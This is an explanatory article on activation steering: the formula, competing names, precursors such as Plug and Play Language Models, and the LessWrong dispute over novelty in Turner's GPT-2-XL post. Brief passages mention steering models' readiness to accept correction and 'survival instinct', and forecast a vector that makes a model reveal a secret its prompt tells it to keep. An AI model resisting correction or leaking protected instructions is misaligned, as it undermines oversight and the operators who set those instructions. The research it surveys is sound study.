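# Names and framings of activation steering in alignment forums and NLP research

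## Adding a vector inside a language model

Activation steering is a technique for changing what a large language model produces without retraining it or rewording the request. As the model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers at every stage. Someone with access to the model's internals can add another list to one of these, and the model continues computing from the altered values. A well-chosen list can make the output friendlier or more truthful, or make it turn to the subject of weddings whatever the question was. The technique spread in 2023, when several groups published versions of it within months of one another, and it now goes by many names, including activation addition, activation engineering, inference-time intervention, representation engineering and "steering vectors". Some of these names refer to the same procedure, while others only overlap, and at least one,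 representation engineering, has taken on a broader meaning as later authors have used it.

The groups came from two research cultures. One focuses on the risks of advanced AI and holds many of its discussions on internet forums. The other is natural language processing (NLP), the academic field that studies how computers handle human language, where researchers had been working on the style and content of generated text for years before 2023. The two cultures differ a good deal on who gets the credit and which experiments count as a test.

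### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers. In a transformer, every token position has its own vector, an ordered list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and passes through a stack of layers, each of which takes the vector as input and adds something to it. Within a layer, several attention heads work in parallel to carry information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. In GPT-2-XL, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, it holds 1,600 numbers. Training fixes the model's weights, but the model computes new activations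 for every text.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the starting encoding and the contributions of all earlier layers. This makes addition a natural way to intervene, because a vector added at a middle layer enters the sum like the output of any other component, and the later layers process it along with the rest.

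### The formula and a worked example

All the names in the opening paragraph share, at their core, one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token position. The steering vector v is a list of the same length. The coefficient c is a single number that sets how strong the push is and, through its sign, which way it goes. The result, h′, replaces h, and the rest of the model runs on from there. (Other papers write α, λ or m for the coefficient.)

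Suppose a toy model has three numbers per activation. At the chosen layer, it computes (2, 1, 0) for the prompt "Love" and (0, 1, 1) for the opposite prompt "Hate". Subtracting the second from the first gives v = (2, 0, −1), where the middle entry is zero because it is the same for both prompts. If a new text produces the activation (1, 1, 1) at the same layer, adding cv with c = 0.5 gives h′ = (1, 1, 1) + (1, 0, −0.5) = (2, 1, 0.5). With c = −0.5, the activation moves in the opposite direction, to (0, 1, 1.5).

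The usual justification for expecting a fixed vector to change the meaning of the output in an orderly way is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction in its activation space, so moving along that direction yields more or less of the concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which holds for all concepts, from a weak one, which holds for some. They count successful steering among the evidence for the weak version, but list enough counterexamples to treat the hypothesis as only a useful approximation. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) defends steering as a serious way of adapting models and also relies only on the weak version.

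### Five choices that make a method

The formula leaves many details open, and papers fill them in differently. Readers can compare these details to tell whether two names mean the same thing. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest inventory of them, collected from more than 130 papers.

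Steering methods differ mainly in how researchers find v. One method is gradient search, which keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts a starting vector step by step until the model gives the wanted output. Another is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish two kinds of activations, and then use its weights as v. (A probe can also identify where to add a vector found another way.) A third is the subtraction in the toy example, which needs no training. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, also supply candidates, but someone must then work out which direction corresponds to which concept.

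A researcher can compute the difference from one pair of prompts or average the differences over hundreds of pairs. Suppose a second pair of prompts gives (2, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 2), whose difference is (0, 2, −1). Averaging this with the first difference gives (1, 1, −1). Averaging the two positive activations, averaging the two negative ones, and subtracting the averages gives the same result: (2, 1.5, 0.5) − (1, 0.5, 1.5) = (1, 1, −1). So "the mean difference over contrast pairs" and "difference-in-means" describe the same vector whenever the examples come in pairs, as Wehner and colleagues point out. Authors who use the two phrases may believe they are doing different things.

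Researchers can add a vector to the residual stream, the output of an MLP, or the outputs of selected attention heads, at one layer or many.

Papers often mention only in passing which token positions they steer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers two settings, one that adds the vector at every token including the prompt and one that adds it only at generated tokens. Other methods steer only at the last token of the request, so the effect has to carry forward to later tokens. Wehner and colleagues note that steering at every generated token can work better but also does more damage to the model's general abilities.

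The coefficient c has meaning only relative to the length of v. For example, (4, 0, −2) with c = 0.25 produces exactly the same shift as (2, 0, −1) with c = 0.5, so a reader cannot compare coefficients across papers without knowing how each one scaled its vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes the effect of steering as fragile and very sensitive to strength, and finding a good value usually means generating text at many strengths and comparing the results. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. As the strength grew, the models' leaning towards the target concept first rose roughly in a straight line and then flattened out. Their ability to produce coherent, on-task text was highest near zero strength and fell from there.

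In some methods described as steering, the size of the added vector depends on the activation, so the formula doesn't cover them. One common variant subtracts the activation's component along v, which varies from one activation to another. In the toy model, that component is one fifth of v for the activation (1, 1, 1), and subtracting it leaves (0.6, 1, 1.2).

The last choice is the purpose of steering, which Barez and colleagues divide into control and experiment. If steering along some direction changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence that the direction matters to the model's computation. When the purpose is control, the targets range from sentiment and politeness to behaviours that worry people in AI safety. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), for example, includes among its targets a model's readiness to accept correction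 and its "survival instinct".

Two papers use the same method, even under different names, if they take v from the same source, add it at the same place and token positions, and treat its strength the same way. A paper's purpose doesn't change the method, but it determines what the paper measures, which work it uses for comparison and whom it cites, so one method can end up with two literatures.

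### The names, one line each

- Steering vector: the v of the formula, however obtained. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, credit the term to Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 found such vectors by gradient search.
- Activation engineering: Turner and colleagues' umbrella name for modifying activations at run time in order to control the output.
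- Activation addition (ActAdd): Turner and colleagues' own method, which takes v from a single pair of prompts.
- Contrastive activation addition (CAA): the method of Panickssery and colleagues, which averages over many pairs. Panickssery formerly published as Rimsky, and many citations carry that name.
- Inference-time intervention (ITI): Li and colleagues' method of 2023, which shifts selected attention heads towards truthful answers.
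- Representation engineering (RepE): Zou and colleagues' programme of 2023 for reading and controlling concepts in activations, and for some later authors the name of the whole field.

"Activation steering" is the most neutral name for this family of methods, since it isn't tied to any one paper. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats "activation engineering" and "representation engineering" as synonyms, but Wehner and colleagues chose "representation engineering" because they wanted a broader term that also covers methods that change a model's weights so that it produces the desired activations by itself. "Steering" on its own is used even more loosely. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* notes that some authors use it for instruction following or prompt engineering, but restricts it to vectors added while the model runs.

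### Where steering stops

Turner and colleagues classify the ways of influencing a trained model by where the intervention happens. Prompting changes the input text. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on new examples. Weight editing also changes weights, but in a targeted way, for example to replace one stored fact. Decoding methods leave the model's internals unchanged and alter the scores, called logits, that the model assigns to each candidate for the next token. Activation steering leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged and alters the numbers the model computes between input and output, but only while the vector is being added.

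A decoding method can closely resemble activation steering. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly each word is associated with, for example, polite writing, and add a fixed bonus to the scores of the most polite candidates at each step. They also call this steering, but they add the constant to the final scores (logits) rather than to the activations, and the method needs no access to the model's layers. Their survey of the field treats activation-based and logit-level steering separately.

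Steering is less distinct from changing a model's weights than the definitions suggest. Many steps inside a model multiply an input x by a matrix of weights W and then add a fixed vector b, the bias. Adding a steering vector c·v to the result gives W·x + b + c·v, which is the same as changing the bias to b + c·v. Xu and colleagues use this identity to put steering and fine-tuning into a single formula. In their scheme, steering changes only the bias, while LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small correction to the weights, changes only W. A change to W moves each activation by an amount that depends on the activation, whereas a steering vector moves them all by the same c·v. The identity holds only if the vector is added at every position. A vector added at only a few tokens, or switched off for some requests, has no equivalent in a fixed set of weights.

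Prompting is also hard to separate from steering, because a prompt works by changing activations too. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of activation steering that is strong at some tokens and very weak at others. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a continuum from prompts through temporary activation vectors to permanent weight changes.

Despite these overlaps, the distinction between steering activations and changing weights still matters. A task vector, as Ilharco and colleagues define it, is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. People add and subtract task vectors to change a model's behaviour, but they do so in the weights, not the activations. Ostermann and colleagues cite task vectors as evidence that steering methods combine well, although their paper sets out to distinguish steering from changes to weights, so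 even careful readers can confuse the two.

### Two places to publish

LessWrong is a public discussion site that grew out of an online community interested in reasoning and decision-making, and it became a main venue for debate about the dangers of advanced AI. The Alignment Forum is its smaller companion for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Authors publish their own posts on both sites. Moderators monitor newcomers, and the Alignment Forum limits who may post there directly, but neither site peer-reviews posts before they appear. Readers judge them afterwards through votes and comments. They tend to ask what a result means for AI risk, such as whether a technique might reveal what a model is hiding or let people correct a dangerous one. A striking demonstration on a single model can start a serious discussion, even if the author hasn't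 shown that the idea is new.

Reviewers at the main NLP and machine-learning conferences, such as ACL, EMNLP and NeurIPS, expect a paper to discuss related work and compare its results with those of earlier methods, called baselines, on shared tasks. They don't expect it to discuss whether those results bear on AI risk. An and colleagues' paper follows this pattern. They define the problem as controllable text generation, the NLP field's established name for making output have chosen attributes, and test on existing datasets for reading level, politeness and toxicity. On the reading-level task, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o as the judge, their method hit the target level in 84.5% of cases, against 37.1% for prompting and 39.0% and 35.1% for two older decoding methods. There are three reading levels, so the baselines did little better than guessing.

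Some steering research moves between alignment forums and academic venues. Turner and colleagues' paper, for example, began as a forum post in May 2023. Preprint servers let anyone post a conference-style manuscript before review. Barez and colleagues cite formally published and non-peer-reviewed work side by side, and print representative citations in two colours so that readers can tell them apart. Steering has also become a conference topic. Ostermann and colleagues searched abstracts from NeurIPS and the ACL family of conferences for 2020 to 2025 and found that steering made up a growing share of methods for adapting models, while fine-tuning's share declined. They found that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning.

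## Controllable text generation before 2023 and the first steering vectors

*A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022), published more than a year before Turner and colleagues' forum post, defined controllable text generation as generating text that satisfies a given condition. An ordinary language model assigns a probability P(Y) to a text Y, while a controllable system works with P(Y|C), the probability of the text given a condition C. The condition might be positive sentiment, a topic, a speaker's personality, a story outline or a poetic form. Zhang and colleagues justify the field by its applications, since story generators have to follow the user's plot, chatbots need a persona, and no application should generate racist or abusive text.

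In 2019, controlling the text a language model generated usually required training. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on text labelled with more than 50 control codes, and its users could choose only among those codes. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with reinforcement learning from human preferences to make its output more positive, and targeting a different attribute required fine-tuning again.

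### The standard tasks and scores

Researchers usually test controllable text generation on sentiment, topic and toxicity, and Turner and colleagues later used sentiment and toxicity to evaluate activation addition. Sentiment tasks include sentiment control and sentiment transfer. In sentiment control, the model continues a neutral opening such as "The potato" in a positive or negative tone. In sentiment transfer, the system receives a finished sentence, often from a Yelp restaurant review, and has to reverse its sentiment but keep the rest of its content. Topic control works like sentiment control, except that the target is a subject such as science or politics. For detoxification, researchers give the model openings that tend to draw out insults or racism and count how often the continuation is toxic.

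Each task needs at least two scores, because a system can easily satisfy the condition by producing gibberish full of the right words. For the attribute, researchers train a separate classifier on labelled examples and report the share of outputs that it places in the right class, or they ask human judges. For fluency, the common automatic measure is perplexity:

PPL = (1/p₁ · 1/p₂ · … · 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

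Here pᵢ is the probability that a language model assigns to the i-th word given the words before it. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/40, the perplexity would be 40. Lower values mean more predictable text, which usually reads more fluently. Zhang and colleagues warn that repetitive text is also predictable, so they mention a second criterion, that perplexity should be close to that of human writing.

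### The Plug and Play Language Model

In December 2019 a team based mainly at Uber AI, the research laboratory of the ride-hailing company, posted a method that needed no training of the language model at all. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, start from Bayes' rule:

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

"Plug and Play Language Models" describes a way to generate text x that has attribute a. An existing language model supplies p(x), which in the paper's experiments was GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. A much smaller attribute model supplies p(a|x), the estimated probability that the text has the attribute. The approach comes from a 2017 method for generating images, also called "plug and play". The name means that users can combine any such attribute model with an unchanged generator.

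For topics, the attribute model is only a list of words. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to those words as the next token. If the list held just "army" and "navy", with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the score would be log 0.03. For sentiment and toxicity, the attribute model is a trained single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute.

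The attribute model then guides GPT-2 through the keys and values, two vectors that each attention head computes for every token and stores at every layer. Later positions take in the earlier text only through these stored vectors, so a change to them affects everything the model generates afterwards. For every new token, the procedure runs as follows:

1. GPT-2 processes the text so far, and the attribute model scores the result.
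2. A backward pass through the network computes a gradient, which gives, for each stored number, how much a small increase would raise the score.
3. The method shifts the stored vectors a short way along the gradient, and repeats the scoring and shifting between three and ten times.
4. GPT-2 computes a new prediction from the shifted vectors, and the next token comes from that prediction.

In symbols, with H for the stored keys and values and ΔH for the shift, which starts at zero, each repetition is

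ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH)

The step size α sets the strength, and γ controls how much the length of the gradient counts. On its own, this procedure soon produces nonsense that satisfies the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a term that penalises predictions far from GPT-2's own, and drew each token from a blend of the shifted and original predictions. They could then generate several samples and keep the one with the best attribute score.

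ΔH corresponds to c·v in the formula h′ = h + c·v. But the method recomputes ΔH for every token from the text so far and spreads it over many layers, so it produces no fixed vector that could be saved and added to another text. In the first version of *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) called the method an "early antecedent" of activation engineering, which seems a fair description.

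### What the shifted activations achieved

Dathathri and colleagues compared four variants to separate the effect of shifting the activations from the effect of picking the best sample. For topic control, they generated 420 texts per variant across seven topics and 20 openings. For sentiment control, they used 15 openings. Nine human annotators judged topic and sentiment and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

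| Variant | On topic | Perplexity (topic) | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 39.85 | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Unchanged GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 38.39 | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Shifted activations, one sample | 46.9% | 43.62 | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Shifted activations, best of several | 51.7% | 44.04 | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

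On topic control, shifting the activations gained almost 36 percentage points, while picking the best sample gained fewer than five. (The paper's running text attaches its first two topic figures to the wrong variants.) The paper concludes that shifting the model's internal state works better than reweighting its output, partly because the shift also makes related words more likely when they are not on the word list. The sentiment figures support this conclusion less well, since picking the best sample gained 22 points, shifting gained 20, and only doing both produced a large improvement.

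The full method compared well with other systems, considering that it required no training of the language model. In head-to-head comparisons, annotators judged 56.0% of its texts to be on topic, against 50.0% for CTRL, but CTRL did better on sentiment, by 76.7% to 70.0%. On positive sentiment alone, the full method scored 84.4%, while GPT-2 fine-tuned for positivity scored 13.3%. The full method also beat a weighted-decoding baseline, which raises the output scores of the wanted words, by 47.8% to 35.7% on topic. The baseline's text had a lower perplexity than unchanged GPT-2's, 32 against 40, but was the least varied of all the systems' output, so perplexity can be misleading.

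Detoxification used the same procedure with the sign reversed, so each step moved away from what a toxicity classifier recognised as toxic. Wallace and colleagues had found strings of text that reliably cause GPT-2 to produce racist output. With those strings as prompts, the share of toxic continuations fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. Results were less clear for ordinary prompts consisting only of the name of an ethnic or religious group, where the toxic share fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

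### One vector for one sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters introduced the term "steering vector" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, which came out in May 2022 in *Findings of ACL*, a publication of the main NLP conference. They asked whether a frozen model already contains what it needs to produce any given sentence, so that the right vector would be enough to make the model produce it. Subramani had studied a version of this question in 2019 with Bowman and Cho, testing whether LSTMs, an older type of language model, could recover arbitrary sentences from a single vector.

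In the 2022 paper, the model is the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. For a target sentence x with tokens x₁ to x_T, the search looks for the vector z that maximises

log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + … + log p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1}, z)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model, with z added to its activations, gives to the correct next token. For example, if a trial vector yields probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for a three-word sentence, the natural logarithms sum to about −1.02. The maximum sum is 0, reached when the model gives every correct word a probability of 1. The search starts from a random z and follows the gradient for up to 500 steps.

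To check the result, Subramani and colleagues gave the model only a beginning-of-sentence marker and the vector, and took the most probable token at each step. They compared the output with the target using BLEU, which measures how many of the short word sequences in one text also occur in another, with 100 meaning a complete match. The targets came from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia, and ranged from five to 128 words.

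Recovery depended heavily on where Subramani and colleagues added the vector. Adding it after the self-attention step of layer 6 at every token position gave perfect recovery, with a BLEU of 100. Adding it only at the first position still scored 99.80, so one addition at the start was enough to determine a whole sentence. Almost every layer apart from the first and last worked nearly as well. Adding the vector to the initial encoding of the tokens scored only 33.99, and adding it just before the model's final scores gave 6.72. Placing it among the input tokens as an artificial prompt also worked less well than adding it inside the model. One such vector scored 81.7, and 50 of them reached only 98.5. Subramani and colleagues suggested that control methods that act on the output scores might improve by changing the model's hidden states instead. Dathathri and colleagues had reached a similar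 view from their topic experiments.

The vectors rely on what the model has learned about language, even though each is large enough to store its sentence directly. At 16 bits per number, one vector takes up 1,536 bytes, while Subramani and colleagues estimate 896 bytes for a 128-word sentence as plain text. They found that recovery was lower for sentences with the words shuffled than for real ones, and lowest for random strings of tokens. Distances between vectors correlated at about 0.52 with human ratings of how similar two sentences are, against 0.47 for averaged activations from BERT, an earlier Google model, and 0.77 for a BERT variant fine-tuned on related data. In two examples, Subramani and colleagues moved step by step from one sentence's vector to another's, and most of the points in between produced well-formed text that mixed the two sentences. When they drew 24 new vectors from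 a normal distribution fitted to 4,000 existing ones, only five produced full sentences, and the rest gave single words or short phrases.

### From sentences to sentiment

The style-transfer experiment comes much closer to what later authors did. Subramani and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp sentences, found a steering vector for each, averaged the vectors within each group and subtracted one average from the other. They called the result an offset vector. To turn a negative sentence positive, they added the offset, multiplied by a strength λ, to that sentence's own steering vector:

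ẑ = z_source + λ · (z̄_positive − z̄_negative)

They then added ẑ after the self-attention step of layer 7, at the first position only, and the model generated a new sentence. With λ at 0.5 or 1.0, the model reproduced "the desserts were very bland" unchanged, and at 1.5 it produced "the desserts were very tasty". In the positive-to-negative direction, "the taste is excellent!" became a repetitive passage about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.0. Higher values of λ often produced repetition, the same trade-off between control and fluency that Dathathri and colleagues had faced.

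They scored the outputs with a sentiment classifier and measured how much of the original sentence survived by computing BLEU between input and output. They called this second score Self-BLEU, following earlier work on style transfer. Zhang and colleagues use the same name for the average BLEU between pairs of generated texts, which measures how varied a system's output is, so the two papers' Self-BLEU scores are not comparable.

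The method by Subramani and colleagues performed about as well as autoencoders, which earlier researchers had trained to compress sentences into vectors and rebuild them. Several techniques from machine translation did much better than both, though Subramani and colleagues note that these had a different test set and used the training data directly. Their method needed only 100 labeled sentences per class and was still competitive with ten.

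A further test, on StylePTB, a benchmark of small edits, is harder to interpret. They report beating a fine-tuned GPT-2 on most tasks, and the published figures show their method ahead on seven of the twelve where both have a score. The score measures single-word overlap with the correct answer, and an unedited sentence already shares most of its words with a lightly edited one. They used a λ of 0.25, and in their printed Yelp examples most sentences came back unchanged even at 0.5. Part of this success may therefore come from leaving the text alone.

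### What "steering" meant in 2022

Dathathri and colleagues had already used the verb "steer" in their abstract, where they described using attribute models "to steer text generation", and had titled the section containing their update rule "Steering generation". In their review of related work, they wrote that Subramani's 2019 study had steered a model to recover sentences, and that Gu, Chen and their co-authors had used small neural networks to steer language models. In this usage, a researcher could steer a model by almost any method that left most of it unchanged.

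Subramani and colleagues added the noun "steering vector." They write "We call these vectors steering vectors" and cite no earlier source for the phrase, so they presumably regarded it as their own. They define it narrowly, as a vector that makes the model generate one particular sentence exactly, so each new sentence needs a new search for its own vector. A later author who writes of a "truthfulness steering vector" means a direction that should work across many prompts and leave the wording open.

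The closest equivalent in the 2022 paper is the offset vector, which represents an attribute and is computed as a difference between averages. Its multiplier λ plays the same role as the coefficient c. But Subramani and colleagues averaged vectors they had found by gradient search, whereas the difference-in-means vectors that became common in 2023 average the activations a model computes while processing example texts. They also added the offset only to the steering vector of an existing sentence, so their experiment doesn't show whether the offset alone would make an ordinary continuation more positive. They can be credited with the term "steering vector", but crediting them with steering by concept depends on the sentiment experiment.

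Subramani and colleagues cite several autoencoder papers that had already used offset vectors to change the style of sentences. Their contribution was to do this inside a language model that had not been trained for the purpose.

### Where the survey placed changes to activations

Zhang and colleagues first posted their survey in January 2022, four months before Subramani and colleagues' paper appeared, and last revised it in August 2023. They sort the methods into three classes by how each one uses the pretrained model, and the final version divides these into eight subclasses:

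- Fine-tuning changes some or all of the weights, or trains a small addition around frozen ones. Its subclasses are adapters (small extra modules inserted between the layers), prompts, reinforcement learning and instruction tuning.
- Retraining or refactoring builds a new conditional model or alters the architecture. CTRL belongs here.
- Post-processing keeps the weights fixed and acts while the model generates. It has two subclasses, depending on whether the extra component needs training together with the frozen model.

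Zhang and colleagues do not define any class of methods by changes to activations. They place the Plug and Play Language Model under post-processing, in a subclass they call "guided strategies", next to methods that multiply or add to the next-token probabilities. They illustrate post-processing with a module that re-ranks those probabilities so that "happy" becomes the most likely word after "I am always". Yet they write that the Plug and Play method's gradient "drives the hidden activation". They classify methods by what has to be trained and how many resources that takes. Where a method intervenes hardly matters for that question, so one that shifts keys and values at every layer can be grouped with one that edits the final scores.

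Subramani and colleagues had grouped the same work differently. To explain why they chose to change hidden states, they listed adapters, the Plug and Play method and the autoencoder offsets together as successful "hidden layer manipulations". The survey classes adapters as fine-tuning and Plug and Play as post-processing. Their own method would have been hard to place in the survey because it leaves the weights alone and acts during generation, like post-processing, but finds its vector much as prefix tuning does. Prefix tuning, which freezes the model and trains a few extra vectors as an artificial prompt, is classed as fine-tuning by Zhang and colleagues.

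The survey does not cite Subramani and colleagues' paper, even in its August 2023 revision, so the question did not arise. That revision covers ChatGPT and GPT-4 and proposes a new task for the field, making sure that generated content is "aligned with human values".

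## The GPT-2-XL forum post and the argument over its related work

In May 2023, Alex Turner, Monte MacDiarmid, David Udell, Lisa Thiergart and Ulisse Mini published *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Thiergart's LessWrong profile shows the post with 439 points and 98 comments, and the site's moderators curated it. Many commenters suggested new vectors to try or offered theories of why the method worked. The sharpest exchange was about how much of the idea was new and which earlier work the team should have discussed.

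### What the team called its work, and what it hoped for

Turner's team wrote that they were coining the phrase "activation engineering" for techniques that steer a model by modifying its activations. They presented it as a complement to prompt engineering and fine-tuning. The term covered more than adding vectors, and another of their examples was switching off the output of an attention head. They called their own method "activation addition", and a user specifies it with a steering prompt, a coefficient and a layer. They adopted the existing term "steering vector" for the values added, but used it in a slightly different sense. Subramani and colleagues had searched for one vector per sentence, whereas in the post a steering prompt of several tokens gives one vector of 1,600 numbers for each token, and the team added each vector at a different position.

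The project's earlier name was "algebraic value editing". Thomas Kwa, an enthusiastic reader of the post, called the name pretentious, saying that nobody knows what a model's values are, let alone how to edit them. Turner answered that he had phased it out for that reason, and that it remained only in the code repository and in some prediction markets about the project.

The team still had the ambition behind the old name, as they suspected that activation additions could adjust the goals a network pursues while it runs. They reasoned from shard theory, which holds that a trained network has many goals, each triggered by certain situations, and no single overarching one. If that is right, the active goal depends on the current situation, and a network stores that kind of information in its activations, not in its weights. Adding the right vector could then activate a goal the network already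 has. The team had some evidence from a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. When they subtracted a "cheese vector" from its activations, it behaved as if the cheese were not there.

They hedged this, writing that users might one day reconfigure a model's alignment by adding a "be nice" vector with a coefficient of 3, or that the technique might only allow cute and fairly unimportant changes of style. Turner gave a 65% chance that within eight months a competent team could find a vector that makes a model reveal a secret its prompt tells it to keep.

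In the opening demonstration, which the team picked as the best of 30 attempts, a "Love" vector led GPT-2-XL to continue "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful" instead of an insult. In a more systematic test, a "weddings" vector lowered the model's perplexity on sentences about weddings to 0.875 of its normal value and barely changed it on sentences about the shipping industry (0.994). Putting the word "weddings" in front of the text instead raised perplexity on the shipping sentences to 1.132 times normal.

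### What they claimed to be first at

The team acknowledged that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to their residual streams, and claimed only to be the first to do so without using machine optimization to find the vectors. They used the term machine optimization for procedures such as the gradient search in Subramani and colleagues' paper. The post's appendix named that paper as the most closely related work and described it as "highly similar to ours in many ways". The appendix also covered the Plug and Play Language Model, methods that train artificial prompts, and the word arithmetic of 2013, in which the vector for "king" plus the difference between "woman" and "man" lands near "queen".

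The appendix also included image models, where researchers had been subtracting averages for years. In 2016, seven years before the post, White computed a "smile vector" by subtracting the mean vector for pictures of non-smiling faces from the mean for smiling ones. This is difference-in-means, and it involves no optimization. So the claim to be first without optimization depends heavily on the words "language model".

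Even with that restriction, commenters suggested possible earlier work. One pointed to a 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues, in which graduate students looked for meaningful directions inside a language model by reading the top 30 words associated with each one. Another described their own EMNLP 2022 paper, which built a "type vector" from words in a model's vocabulary and used it to indicate to the model the expected type of answer. Neither commenter said these papers had done exactly what the post did, and the discussion went no further.

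The rest of the post was less restrained than the priority claim. One heading described activation additions as "a new way of interacting with LLMs", and the conclusion called them "brand new". The summary of prior work near the top put these phrases in context, but readers who skimmed the headings might have missed it.

### The comment thread

The argument began when Dan H, a machine-learning researcher, asked whether posts like this one could have more thorough sections on related work. He wrote that empirical papers usually mention ten or more earlier works. He had spent many minutes looking for a mention of *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, the December 2022 paper in which Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors, before finding one sentence about it in a footnote.

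Habryka, a LessWrong moderator, replied that he had counted about ten works in the section and its footnotes. He said he didn't know the literature well enough to tell whether something crucial was missing, but the number seemed adequate to him. He added that the comments were a good place to add links.

Part of the disagreement came from a stray formatting break in the middle of the related-work section, which led Dan H to think the section ended after two entries. When another commenter pointed this out, he conceded the mistake but kept his main objection. He wrote that the works after the break were much older and that the one he considered closest still had only a footnote. He had seen a good number of papers in the past year that steered models by arithmetic on their internal representations, and he expected that many forum readers were new to the idea and would overrate its novelty.

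Kwa had called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen. Dan H then asked what it implied about the forum's ability to spot relevant progress made elsewhere if academics with no particular interest in existential risk had published a similar idea months earlier.

One commenter, whose name is missing from the stored copies of the thread, argued that task vectors are really different from the new method, because deriving one takes many backward passes over a lot of data, while the new method needs only forward passes on a tiny amount. Dan H accepted the point about efficiency and asked whether the new method performed worse as a result. The commenter agreed that a reviewer could sensibly request a direct test, for example on reducing toxicity, but nobody in the thread ran one.

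The shared vocabulary misled people in another exchange. A commenter wondered whether subtracting some sort of "violence vector" could improve on an earlier project by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had tried to stop a model from writing about people getting hurt. Someone replied by citing results on toxic text from Ilharco and colleagues' paper, in which the researchers had also subtracted vectors. A member of Turner's team objected that those vectors were differences between weights, and that "negative vectors" in that sense were not obviously comparable to activation additions.

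### What jsteinhardt objected to

The most detailed criticism came from jsteinhardt, an academic who had complained about the forum before. In an earlier comment, collected in LessWrong's *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, jsteinhardt wrote that most posts there neither cite related work nor explain how their ideas relate to it. A reader who skims a post and finds something familiar therefore can't easily tell whether it adds anything, and jsteinhardt had come to read almost none of the site's AI content.

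In the thread, jsteinhardt wrote that it was hard to tell whether the post was basically the same as the task-vector paper, and that the current assumption was that it was. jsteinhardt also criticised the forum, writing that Dan H was the only person raising an important point and that a moderator was nitpicking him for it. The comment added that others with the relevant expertise had given up on raising such points, largely because of responses like the moderator's.

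Turner, under the username TurnTrout, answered that the work was very different from the task-vector paper, because his team added a vector while the model ran instead of changing its weights. He offered a reworded paragraph to make this clearer. He also noted that the appendix cited 14 papers, some of which had been in footnotes when Dan H read it. He didn't think Habryka's correction was nitpicking, since it had cleared up Dan H's misreading. He had written the section with jsteinhardt's earlier complaint in mind.

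The reply from jsteinhardt, which took about an hour to write, was friendlier and more specific. It granted that the write-up was far more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong, and then named three bodies of work to which the post belonged:

- Studies of activation vectors in computer vision, which seemed the closest comparison.
- Controllable text generation. Here jsteinhardt linked the survey by Zhang and colleagues and expected that somebody in that field had tried modifying activations, but didn't know for sure.
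- Work on language models that swaps activations between runs (activation patching) or edits them along directions found by probes.

The Plug and Play method had already controlled a model's output by changing its activations. Zhang and colleagues included it in their survey but filed it under post-processing, where a reader looking for changes to activations could easily miss it. Turner's team had described it in their appendix. On this point they knew the NLP literature better than their critic did, and jsteinhardt acknowledged that they had cited work in each of the three areas, "except maybe the second one".

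jsteinhardt's complaint had shifted from missing citations to how the post presented its novelty. In jsteinhardt's view, all this work varied one idea, modifying activations or weights to control what a model does when it runs. A researcher can learn a direction or compute it by averaging, and apply it to activations or weights, in language or vision. jsteinhardt thought the post adapted well-explored ideas to a use its authors cared about, and that the phrase about a new way of interacting with LLMs could mislead readers into thinking the whole approach was unexplored. jsteinhardt cited Kwa's comment as evidence that it had misled readers. That evidence is fairly weak, because Kwa's stated reason was the promise of fine-grained control over a model's internals. He was comparing the post with other alignment work and did not claim that nobody had added vectors before. A few days later he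 edited the comment to rank reinforcement learning from human feedback higher.

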